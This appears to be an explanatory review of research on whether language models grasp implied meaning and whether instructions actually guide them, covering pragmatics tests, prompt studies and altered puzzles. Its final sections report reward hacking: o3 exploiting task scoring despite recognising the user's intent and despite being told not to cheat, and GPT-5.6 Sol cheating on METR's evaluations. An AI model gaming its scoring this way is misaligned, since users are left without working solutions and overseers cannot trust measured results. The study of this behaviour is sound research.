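If all three objects were equally likely beforehand, a listener who hears "square" should compare the figures in the last column:

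P(blue square) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 60%

The green square gets the other 40%. It is less likely because a speaker who had it in mind would probably have said "green".

Now remove "green" from the list of permitted words. A speaker who has the green square in mind can only say "square", so the last column changes from 1/3 to 1 for that object. The speaker still says "square" half the time for the blue square, which gives:

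P(blue square) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3

The green square is now twice as likely as the blue one, although the listener heard the same word and sees the same objects.

This is a good test because a listener with a fixed habit of choosing blue would get the first case right but wouldn't switch in the second. The switch is also a better test than the exact figure of 60%, which depends on how strongly the speaker prefers the more effective words. If the speaker squares each word's chance of success before comparing them, the first answer rises to 71%, but the second stays at one third. A listener could have memorised both cases, so a tester would have to vary the shapes, colours and permitted words.

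This approach does not require listeners to do these calculations in their heads. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) explains that the approach aims to provide a mathematical model that researchers can test against data, and that it accepts that real language users are only approximately optimal. If we read it this way, an unusual route conflicts with the model only if it leads to different answers, for example by failing to adjust when the available words change.

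### What models learn from predicting text

A model trained on millions of conversations could have learned that "I have to work" usually means no after an invitation, without understanding why people say it. Most tests of implicature can't detect this, because the usual meaning is also the right one in most of their questions.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, investigated when models acquire this skill by repeating an older test in which a model decides whether an indirect reply means yes or no. GPT-3 had scored 57.7% in the original study, where guessing would get about 50%. OLMo-2, a more recent open model, scored between 70.5% and 75.5%, depending on its size, before any training on instructions or conversations with users. Much of the skill therefore seems to come from predicting text. We would expect this if models learn habits, but also if they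 learn to reason about speakers, because such reasoning would help them predict what people say next.

In the main experiment, 22 models had to explain why a speaker would choose one reply over another. In one item, someone asks a colleague, "Are you going to the gym?" The colleague could say that they have been slacking off and need to catch up, or answer, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the second is a joke that relies on some familiarity. GPT-4.1 marked the explanations out of ten by comparing them with reference explanations that GPT-4o had written and people had checked.

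Models with seven or eight billion parameters that had learned only to predict text scored about 6 on average. Scores rose after training on example answers and rose again, generally to 8 or more, after training on which of two answers people prefer. Progress was less regular in direct comparisons, where GPT-4.1 preferred the explanations that the largest OLMo-2 model gave before it was trained on example answers 57% of the time.

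This experiment is about alternatives, but it doesn't separate inference from habit. The model sees both replies and only has to describe the contrast, so it is giving the kind of justification Grice had in mind, which someone could learn to write from textbooks. The later stages of training may also have raised scores by teaching models to imitate the style of GPT-4o's references, though two human raters agreed reasonably well with GPT-4.1 on a sample.

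### Guessing a number from a clue

In the party game *Wavelength*, one player sees a target on a scale between two opposites and gives a clue, and another player guesses the target from the clue. On a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), one person gave the clue "early winter" for a target of 70, and other people's guesses averaged 76.

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) turned this game into a test with 50 scales and two targets for each. The researchers recruited 708 people, chose the best human clue for each target, and collected 40 human guesses for each chosen clue. They gave the same clues to models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The largest models were nearly as accurate as people, and the guesses of the best model in each family usually correlated above 0.9 with the average human guess.

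The researchers also added the Rational Speech Acts calculation. They replaced the literal listener's guesses with a model's own and had the model suggest clues that the speaker could have given for other numbers. They then worked out which number would best explain the actual clue, as we did with the squares. This hardly improved accuracy, and the quality of the alternative clues made little difference.

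They suggest two explanations. The models' guesses may already have been so concentrated on a few numbers that the calculation could shift them only slightly. Or the models may already have been comparing clues, as Qwen3 often did when it wrote out its reasoning. The results don't show which explanation is right. A model could also do well simply by associating "early winter" with a fairly low temperature.

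A test like the one with the squares would change which clues the speaker was allowed to give. If the speaker had to choose between "midsummer" and "early winter", "early winter" might stand for anything on the cold half of the scale. A listener who took this into account would guess a colder number or become less certain, while one who relied on the association would still say about 75.

The calculation made a clear difference when models gave the clues. The table shows how far, on average, people's guesses were from the target when the clues came from Qwen3-32B or from other people.

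| Source of the clue | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, answering directly | 15.5 |
| Qwen3, reasoning step by step | 14.2 |
| Qwen3, direct, with the calculation | 11.9 |
| Qwen3, step by step, with the calculation | 11.6 |
| People | 9.0 |

With the calculation, the model produced 32 possible clues, and the researchers favoured those that would probably lead a listener to the target. When the target was 60 on a scale from short to long, the model's direct answer was "jeans", and people's guesses averaged 84. The calculation changed the clue to "novella", and the guesses averaged 49. A person's clue, "Hollywood movie", led to an average guess of 59.

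Because the calculation helped this much, Qwen3 can't have been fully considering how its listener would interpret its clues when it chose them by itself. This is better evidence of how the model works than its listening scores are, though it concerns speaking. When Qwen3 was also the listener, its best clues appeared to work better than the human ones, with guesses missing by 6.8 points instead of 9.9. That advantage disappeared with human listeners. Two copies of a model can share associations that people don't have, so success between them is weak evidence that either would understand a person.

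### Training a model to compare alternatives

If people recover implied meanings by comparing alternatives, teaching a model to do the same might make it better at recovering such meanings. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *PRAGREST* with several fairly small open models. The procedure for Qwen3-14B was as follows.

1. The model wrote 6,000 practice questions about implied meaning and kept the half that it rated most suitable.
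2. It answered them under an instruction to compare what the speaker said with what they would have said if they had meant something else.
3. The researchers kept the answers that the model judged correct and trained it to produce them without the instruction.
4. They trained it further by rewarding correct answers.

They also trained a matched version of the model the same way, except that the instruction in the second step was only to reason about the meaning in context. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three existing tests. PragMega covers many kinds of implied meaning, Ludwig has replies that indirectly mean yes or no, and MetoQA has questions about what people mean when they name one thing to refer to another, such as "the White House" for the president's staff.

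| Training | PragMega | Ludwig | MetoQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 81.7 | 82.7 | 71.8 | 78.7 |
| General practice | 84.6 | 84.3 | 76.2 | 81.7 |
| Practice in comparing alternatives | 85.8 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 84.2 |
| People | 86.4 | 86.2 | 80.0 | 84.2 |

The model gained 5.5 points, but general practice also produced a gain of 3, which leaves 2.5 for the comparison of alternatives. Over half of that extra gain was on MetoQA. On PragMega, the two kinds of training differed by only 1.2 points, less than the statistical uncertainty in either score. Across three training runs with the full method, the model averaged 83.6%, and using that figure would reduce its advantage over the matched version to about 2 points.

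This study comes closest of these to separating inference from habit, because the two versions of the model differed only in whether their training included comparisons of alternatives. It gives some evidence that learning to write such comparisons helps. It doesn't establish that the trained model's answers depend on the comparisons, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

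On PragMega, mistakes from taking words too literally fell from 30 to 15, and cases where the model missed the speaker's intention fell from 40 to 22. But inferences that went beyond the evidence did not become rarer. This pattern could also appear if the model had only become more willing to choose non-literal interpretations.

Practice with written reasoning can also have quite narrow effects. In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) trained three very small models on indirect answers. For example, someone asks "Can you make a cake?" and gets the reply "Can birds fly?", which means "yes, obviously". Training that included an explanation of each answer improved accuracy by about 11% compared with training on the answers alone, and the models also improved on kinds of question they hadn't practised.

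Park and colleagues then adapted this method for Qwen3-8B. The model's score on Ludwig rose from 80.3% to 82.8%, but its score on PragMega fell from 73.4% to 69.8%. The training data had included an expanded version of Ludwig, so the model had apparently learned something that suited that kind of question rather than a general way of working out what speakers mean.

### Putting the theory in the prompt

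A simpler approach is to explain a pragmatic theory to the model and ask it to reason using that theory. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) tried this in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, with six models and 520 PragMega questions. In one question, a father is driving while his children fight in the back seat. He says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here," and the model has to pick out what he wanted to convey.

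As controls, the researchers used unrelated theories and ones they had made up. According to their "Distance-Primacy" theory, meaning depends mainly on how far apart the speakers are, and anything that someone says within half a metre of the listener is a command. These are some of the results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

| Instruction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Give only the answer | 84.2% |
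| Think step by step | 87.7% |
| Reason by Grice's theory, with a summary | 94.0% |
| Reason by relevance theory, with a summary | 93.5% |
| Reason by Grice's theory, name only | 90.2% |
| Reason by Distance-Primacy theory, name only | 90.0% |
| Reason by Distance-Primacy theory, with a summary | 86.9% |
| Reason by X-bar theory (a theory of grammar), name only | 81.2% |

Naming Grice's theory helped no more than naming the imaginary one, with scores differing by one question out of 520. This undermines the idea that the name alone led GPT-4o to recall and apply Grice's work. The word "pragmatic" in the imaginary theory's name may have been enough of a hint. The full summaries of the real theories did better than every control, so their content probably mattered.

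That content may have helped by leading the model to reason about the speaker, or it may just have helped by steering it away from the literal answer. In the summary of Grice's theory, a conflict between the literal meaning and a maxim is a sign that the speaker means something else. Sato and colleagues had also left out the parts of PragMega that don't directly test non-literal meaning, so avoiding literal answers in general would have raised a model's score. One way to separate the explanations would be to have the father make the same remark when the children are asleep and the car is quiet, because a model that reasons about him should then conclude that he means it literally.

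We also can't conclude from these results which theory is the better account of understanding. GPT-4o did about equally well with either. Most of the other models did better with Grice's theory, but Sato and colleagues suspect this is because it appears more often in the models' training text.

### Do models recognise intentions at all?

Some philosophers and linguists would say that these experiments can't show that models understand speakers, however well the models score. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that learns to imitate people's messages by listening in on an undersea cable. They argued that a system with access only to text can't learn to connect words with the world or grasp what speakers intend, and they illustrated this with failures in GPT-2's output. Gvoždiak objects that later models have outgrown such failures. This is a fair criticism of the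 GPT-2 examples, but it doesn't answer the argument, which is about what anyone could learn from text alone.

He also mentions a reply from Reto Gubelmann, who argues that words get their meaning from a community's norms for using them, and that these norms leave traces in text that models can learn from. This could explain how a model knows what people usually mean by "I have to work". It less obviously explains how a model could recognise what a particular speaker means when she isn't following the usual pattern.

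Mill's example suggests a way to test this. He noted that we can infer "not all" from "some" only if the speaker knew whether they had seen all the children. If a neighbour has just spent an hour at your house, "I saw some of your children" suggests that one was missing. If the neighbour passed a crowded playground, it doesn't. A model that has only learned that "some" means "not all" would treat the two cases alike, whereas one that keeps track of what the speaker knows would distinguish them. A sceptic might still deny that keeping track of someone's knowledge counts as recognising an intention, but would then have to explain what else recognition requires.

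Gvoždiak worries instead that theories of human conversation don't transfer to models. Grice assumed that both parties are rational and cooperative, and his account depends on the literal truth of what people say. In Gvoždiak's view, models generate words based on probability rather than truth. Gvoždiak thinks the Rational Speech Acts model suits language models better because it accounts for probabilities and how well words serve a purpose.

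The contrast isn't as sharp as he suggests. In the example with the squares, the literal listener starts with the objects a word is true of, and the speaker is cooperative in Grice's sense. Knowing that a model was trained to predict words also doesn't settle how it predicts them. Nanda's network was trained only to predict the answers to sums, and it learned a general method of addition.

A better reason to doubt that the theories transfer is that people may talk to machines differently. All three accounts assume that speakers choose their words with a listener in mind. A user who thinks her assistant takes everything literally might write, "Email the draft to Sam Ortiz, not Sam Patel, and nobody else." A colleague who received this might wonder whether she had fallen out with Patel, but an assistant should probably conclude only that she is being careful. To interpret her correctly, it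 needs to account for what she believes about assistants, which it can't learn from conversations between people.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish guidance on how their models should interpret requests. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to find the most plausible reading of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal. Offering only one word to someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may be too literal, and rewriting an essay's content when someone asks for better flow is probably too liberal. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider the purpose behind a request and any unstated standards, such as keeping to the programming language the person is already using. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its wording, and to ask a question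 or state their assumptions when a request is seriously unclear.

Both companies ask models to interpret users well, but neither requires them to follow Grice's steps or any other particular procedure. A model that quickly and reliably identified what the user meant would satisfy this guidance even if it did so very differently from a person.

But a model can follow the advice about unclear requests only if it can tell when it might be wrong. In the *Wavelength* study, people's guesses were spread over a range of numbers, but the models' guesses were bunched together even when they missed the target. An assistant with the same tendency might pick the right Sam most of the time and still be too confident to ask when the user could have meant either Sam.

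## When a model does what it was told, did the instruction guide it?

Suppose a model receives a film review and the question "Is this review positive?" and answers correctly. The question may have led it to that answer, or it may rate every review it sees, whatever the question. The answer fits the instruction in both cases, but the model followed the instruction only in the first.

A tester can check whether the instruction guided the model by keeping the review and changing the question. If the review is "A dull film that lasts three hours", the answer to "Is this review positive?" is no, and the answer to "Is this review about a film?" is yes. A model that answers no to both is ignoring the question. This is a discriminating test that varies the instruction instead of the puzzle.

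### Learning from a sentence about fish stock

In 2021, researchers often argued that instructions help models learn a task faster, as they help people. Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested this in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* using natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. BERT had used shortcuts on this task. They wrote more than 30 templates of five kinds, most of which put some text between the two sentences.

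| Kind of template | Example of the added text |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Misleading, related task | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Misleading, unrelated task | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | "If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong." |
| Empty | (none) |

The models then saw up to 256 pairs of sentences with the right answers, always in the same template. Webson and Pavlick measured how quickly each model improved at inference, including when the template asked for something else. The largest model was GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters.

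Every model learned as fast with the sentence about bonito flakes as with a proper instruction. Misleading templates had less consistent effects. Each model did better with proper instructions than with at least one of the two misleading kinds, but which kind did more harm varied by model. Most of the empty templates worked much worse than the other templates. But one of them put the gap for the answer between the two sentences, and with it a small model called ALBERT eventually learned nearly as fast as with an instruction. So some of the benefit of the added words may have come from separating the two sentences.

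Learning speed is a weak test of whether a model understands an instruction, though, because the examples also show the task. A person who had seen 32 pairs with answers could probably work out the task and ignore the text about fish stock.

Testing without examples avoids this problem, but most of the models then did little better than chance. The exceptions were versions of T0, a model trained on hundreds of written instructions. The smallest version did about equally well with proper and misleading instructions. Only T0++, the version trained on the most datasets, did measurably better with proper instructions than with every other kind, but it still did surprisingly well with the bad ones.

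### People can ignore an irrelevant instruction too

Webson and Pavlick had assumed that people would do badly without a proper instruction. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) checked this by giving several hundred people online similar templates, with no examples to learn from.

When an instruction was misleading, the researchers chose sentences for which obeying it and judging the inference would give opposite answers. One passage says that a male rabbit is called a "buck" and a female a "doe", and the sentence after it wrongly calls a female rabbit a buck. The instruction asks whether the passage and the sentence have lots of similar words. They do, so someone who obeys the instruction will say yes, while someone who judges the inference will say no.

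People generally followed the misleading instructions. When one instruction asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question, and none of their responses matched the inference answer. T0++ and GPT-4 gave the inference answer every time, and two other models gave it 60% of the time. Across all the misleading instructions, GPT-4 behaved more like people than the other models did, though its results varied a lot between instructions.

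People and models performed similarly when given irrelevant text. After a complaint about the grammar of Middle English, people gave the right inference answer 79% of the time, and the models scored between 67% and 83%. This is sensible, because someone who sees two sentences, an odd remark and a choice between yes and no will try to work out what the question is, and an obvious guess is whether the second sentence follows from the first. The earlier result with irrelevant instructions therefore isn't evidence that models understand instructions less well than people.

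The misleading instructions, however, were misleading only from the researchers' point of view. To the person or model receiving them, they were just the instructions, so a model that judged the inference anyway was doing a task nobody had asked it to do.

### Asking for a wrong answer on purpose

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, repeated the basic test on five sizes of Qwen3.5. Each model first did a familiar task in the usual way. Then, with the same input, it had to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a review's sentiment, or return twice the answer to a word problem. The table shows how often each model repeated its original correct answer under the changed instruction, counting only the items it had got right under the usual one.

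| Parameters | Reading questions | Film reviews | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 96% | 94% | 61% |
| 2 billion | 98% | 84% | 22% |
| 4 billion | 81% | 37% | 20% |
| 9 billion | 25% | 50% | 5% |
| 27 billion | 4% | 9% | 18% |

The reading questions had four options, so a confused model choosing at random would have repeated the correct answer 25% of the time. The two smallest models repeated it nearly every time, which means they were doing the usual task regardless of the new instruction.

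Low figures are harder to interpret. The 9-billion model's 25% could mean that it obeyed three times out of four, but random choice would give the same figure. With word problems, the measure counts only repetitions of the original answer, so a model that returned some other wrong number would seem to have obeyed. The 2-billion model could solve only about 6% of these problems, so its 22% doesn't show that it doubled the answers to the other 78%.

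Each figure is also an average over three wordings of the instruction. When the task was to reverse the sentiment of financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model ignored the instruction 57% of the time. The spread across wordings was so wide that the model must have ignored one wording more than 80% of the time and another hardly ever.

The models also had to answer without writing out any working. To choose a wrong option deliberately, a model must find the right one and then avoid it, and a small model may be unable to do both at once even if it understands the request. Farajidizaji and Raina say their measures show when a model fails to follow an instruction but not why.

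### When a familiar puzzle has changed

Much larger models can also fall back on a familiar task. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, built a test called ReasoningTrap from 84 altered maths problems and 80 altered puzzles. One puzzle is based on Fibonacci's rabbits, whose numbers grow each month as new pairs start to breed. In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so there are only ever two rabbits. A reasoning model treated the pair as temporarily infertile and calculated the usual series. Another puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (moving discs between pegs), and a model treated the statement as a typo. The published examples come from models including o3 and Qwen3-32B.

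To check whether the models had noticed the altered conditions, Jang and colleagues had another model look for them in the first 15 paragraphs of reasoning. Qwen3-32B can answer with or without long written reasoning, which allows a direct comparison on the puzzles:

| Qwen3-32B | Noticed the conditions | Correct answers | Correct when it had noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without long reasoning | 84% | 68% | 74% |
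| With long reasoning | 96% | 37% | 38% |

With long reasoning, the model noticed the conditions more often but solved far fewer puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score also fell with long reasoning, from 73% to 53%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 66% either way. The 80 puzzles are variations on only ten ideas, so a model that goes wrong on one idea can lose many points.

Making Qwen3-32B stop reasoning early raised its accuracy on altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 30% to 51%, but lowered its accuracy on the original problems from 73% to 29%. Long reasoning evidently helped when the familiar method was the right one. Reminding the model to take the altered problems as written raised its accuracy on them less, to between 36% and 43%.

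Newer models make similar mistakes when they answer without extended reasoning. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 popular riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is just that Monday comes three days after Friday.

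Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred people did better on the altered riddles (80.5%) than on the genuine ones (50.5%). About nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, and usually identified the altered riddles as having a plain answer.

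Memory seems to explain part of this. When a model could recite a riddle from its opening words, it was more likely to solve that riddle and less likely to solve the altered version. But the researchers excluded people's answers to riddles they already knew, so the study compared models that had been exposed to many of the riddles with people who mostly hadn't. Someone who had heard the riddle about the horse might also answer "Friday is his horse" without listening to the end. The altered riddles also still include the question "How is this possible?", even though a cowboy arriving on Friday and leaving on Monday needs no explanation.

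### Instructions about the method

Users sometimes specify the route as well as the result, for example by telling a model to plan before starting a puzzle. Whether the model's solution is correct doesn't show whether it planned.

In *TopoBench* (2026), researchers told DeepSeek-v3.2 to plan, backtrack or correct itself while solving hard grid puzzles. Its accuracy fell by 10 to 16 percentage points with each instruction, and the researchers concluded that it had ignored the advice and followed its own way of solving problems. But if the model had ignored an instruction completely, its accuracy should not have changed. With 50 hard puzzles in each condition, the drop amounts to between five and eight puzzles, which could easily be chance. Either way, accuracy doesn't show whether the model planned.

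It is easier to observe how a model carries out an instruction when the model controls a robot. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) tested models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. After a robot failed a task, the researchers ran it again with an added correction about how to move, or with a neutral sentence that told it to follow the instruction and succeed. For some models, more of these repeat attempts succeeded with the neutral sentence than with the corrections. But in models trained with added sentences of this kind, the robot's movements followed the directions in the corrections. Those corrections guided the robot even where they didn't help it finish the task, which success rates alone might not show.

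### Recognising what the user wants and doing something else

The failures so far could all come from missing or misreading the request. A model may also recognise what the user wants and do something else. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, describes models that got high scores on programming and research tasks by exploiting the scoring instead of solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. The model gets a high score by an unintended route but doesn't produce the working solution that the score was supposed to measure.

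METR asked o3 ten times whether one such plan fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. METR concludes that models like o3 use such plans because their aims differ from the user's, not because they can't understand what the user wants.

The answers support METR's conclusion but don't prove it. METR asked the question after o3 had produced its plan, so o3 might have recognised the conflict only when asked about it. The wording could also have invited a "no". o3 didn't answer "no" to everything, since it reliably answered "yes" about its exploits on some other tasks, but those answers suggest that it had misjudged what users wanted on those tasks, or at least misreported it. It would be better to ask the model before it acts and to include honest plans among those it judges.

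METR also applied the basic test by changing the instruction, running one task 20 times with each of four additions to the prompt. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to exploit the scoring in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with real research, o3 planned to exploit the scoring in 14 of 20 runs. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial reason to score well, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. It adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and that a few used them.

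By this test alone, o3 looks like the small Qwen models, because its behaviour mostly stayed the same when the instruction changed. Only its answers about the user's intention suggest a different explanation.

Instructions work better in other settings. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight situations, including sales, customer service and programming. Telling a model not to exploit a particular feature made it do so substantially less often, though it still sometimes did. The instruction must therefore have made a difference in many runs.

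They also compared four pairs of models before and after training that rewards successful reasoning. In every pair, the later model exploited the scoring more often, by 32% to 170%. Some of the earlier models had trouble making any progress in the more complicated situations, so they exploited the scoring less there because they had no opportunity to, not because the instructions guided them more.

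### One model, three scores

When a model exploits the scoring, whoever reports the results has to decide how to count the exploits. Suppose a model solves four out of ten tasks properly, exploits the scoring on another four and fails the last two. Its success rate is 40% if exploits count as failures and 80% if they count as successes. If the tester discards those four tasks, the rate is four out of six, or 67%.

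METR (2026) faced this choice when it set out to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defined cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. On its standard test software, it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model.

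| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's news report *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and the highest at nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measure of what the model can do.

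The estimates would measure different things even if they were precise. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the task as asked. This may understate its competence, because a model that took a forbidden shortcut might have succeeded without it. Counting cheating as success measures how good the model is at getting the score, which is of little use to someone who needs working software. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. If the model could not have done those tasks without cheating, leaving them out makes it look more capable than it is.

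### Understanding without complying

Someone can understand an instruction without complying with it. An employee, for example, can understand a request to work late and still go home at five. So when a model's behaviour doesn't change when the instruction does, we know it hasn't complied, but we need more evidence before we can say it hasn't understood.

That evidence seems to support different conclusions about the infertile rabbits and o3's exploits. The model that changed "permanently" to "temporarily" had read the word but thought the user couldn't have meant it. It misunderstood what the user meant, even though it could have explained the word. When o3 answered "no" ten times, it was right about what the user wanted, so its failure looks much more like that of the employee who goes home.

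One could object that a system which never acts on an instruction doesn't understand it, however well it talks. If a pupil could always say what "add 2" requires but never added 2, we would wonder whether the explanations were just recitation. This objection has some force against a model that never follows instructions, but less against o3, which METR caught exploiting the scoring in only 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks, although it did so in every run of one other task.

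It isn't always possible to tell the two kinds of failure apart. One of METR's tasks allowed models to use only a few specified operations, and they often used others. METR couldn't tell whether the models were breaking the rule to get a higher score or had lost track of it, so it left the task out of its count.

In such cases, a tester could show the model other people's completed answer sheets. A small Qwen model that keeps choosing correct options could be given two sheets and asked which one follows the instruction to answer incorrectly. If it reliably picked the right sheet, it would have understood the instruction but failed to carry it out. If it couldn't, it probably hadn't understood the instruction, though it might just be bad at comparing answer sheets.

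Rewording an instruction gives another clue to why a model didn't follow it. The 9-billion Qwen model followed one wording but not another that asked for the same thing, so it probably had trouble understanding the request. None of the rewordings METR tried made much difference to o3, which apparently already understood the task, so explaining it again would give it no new information.
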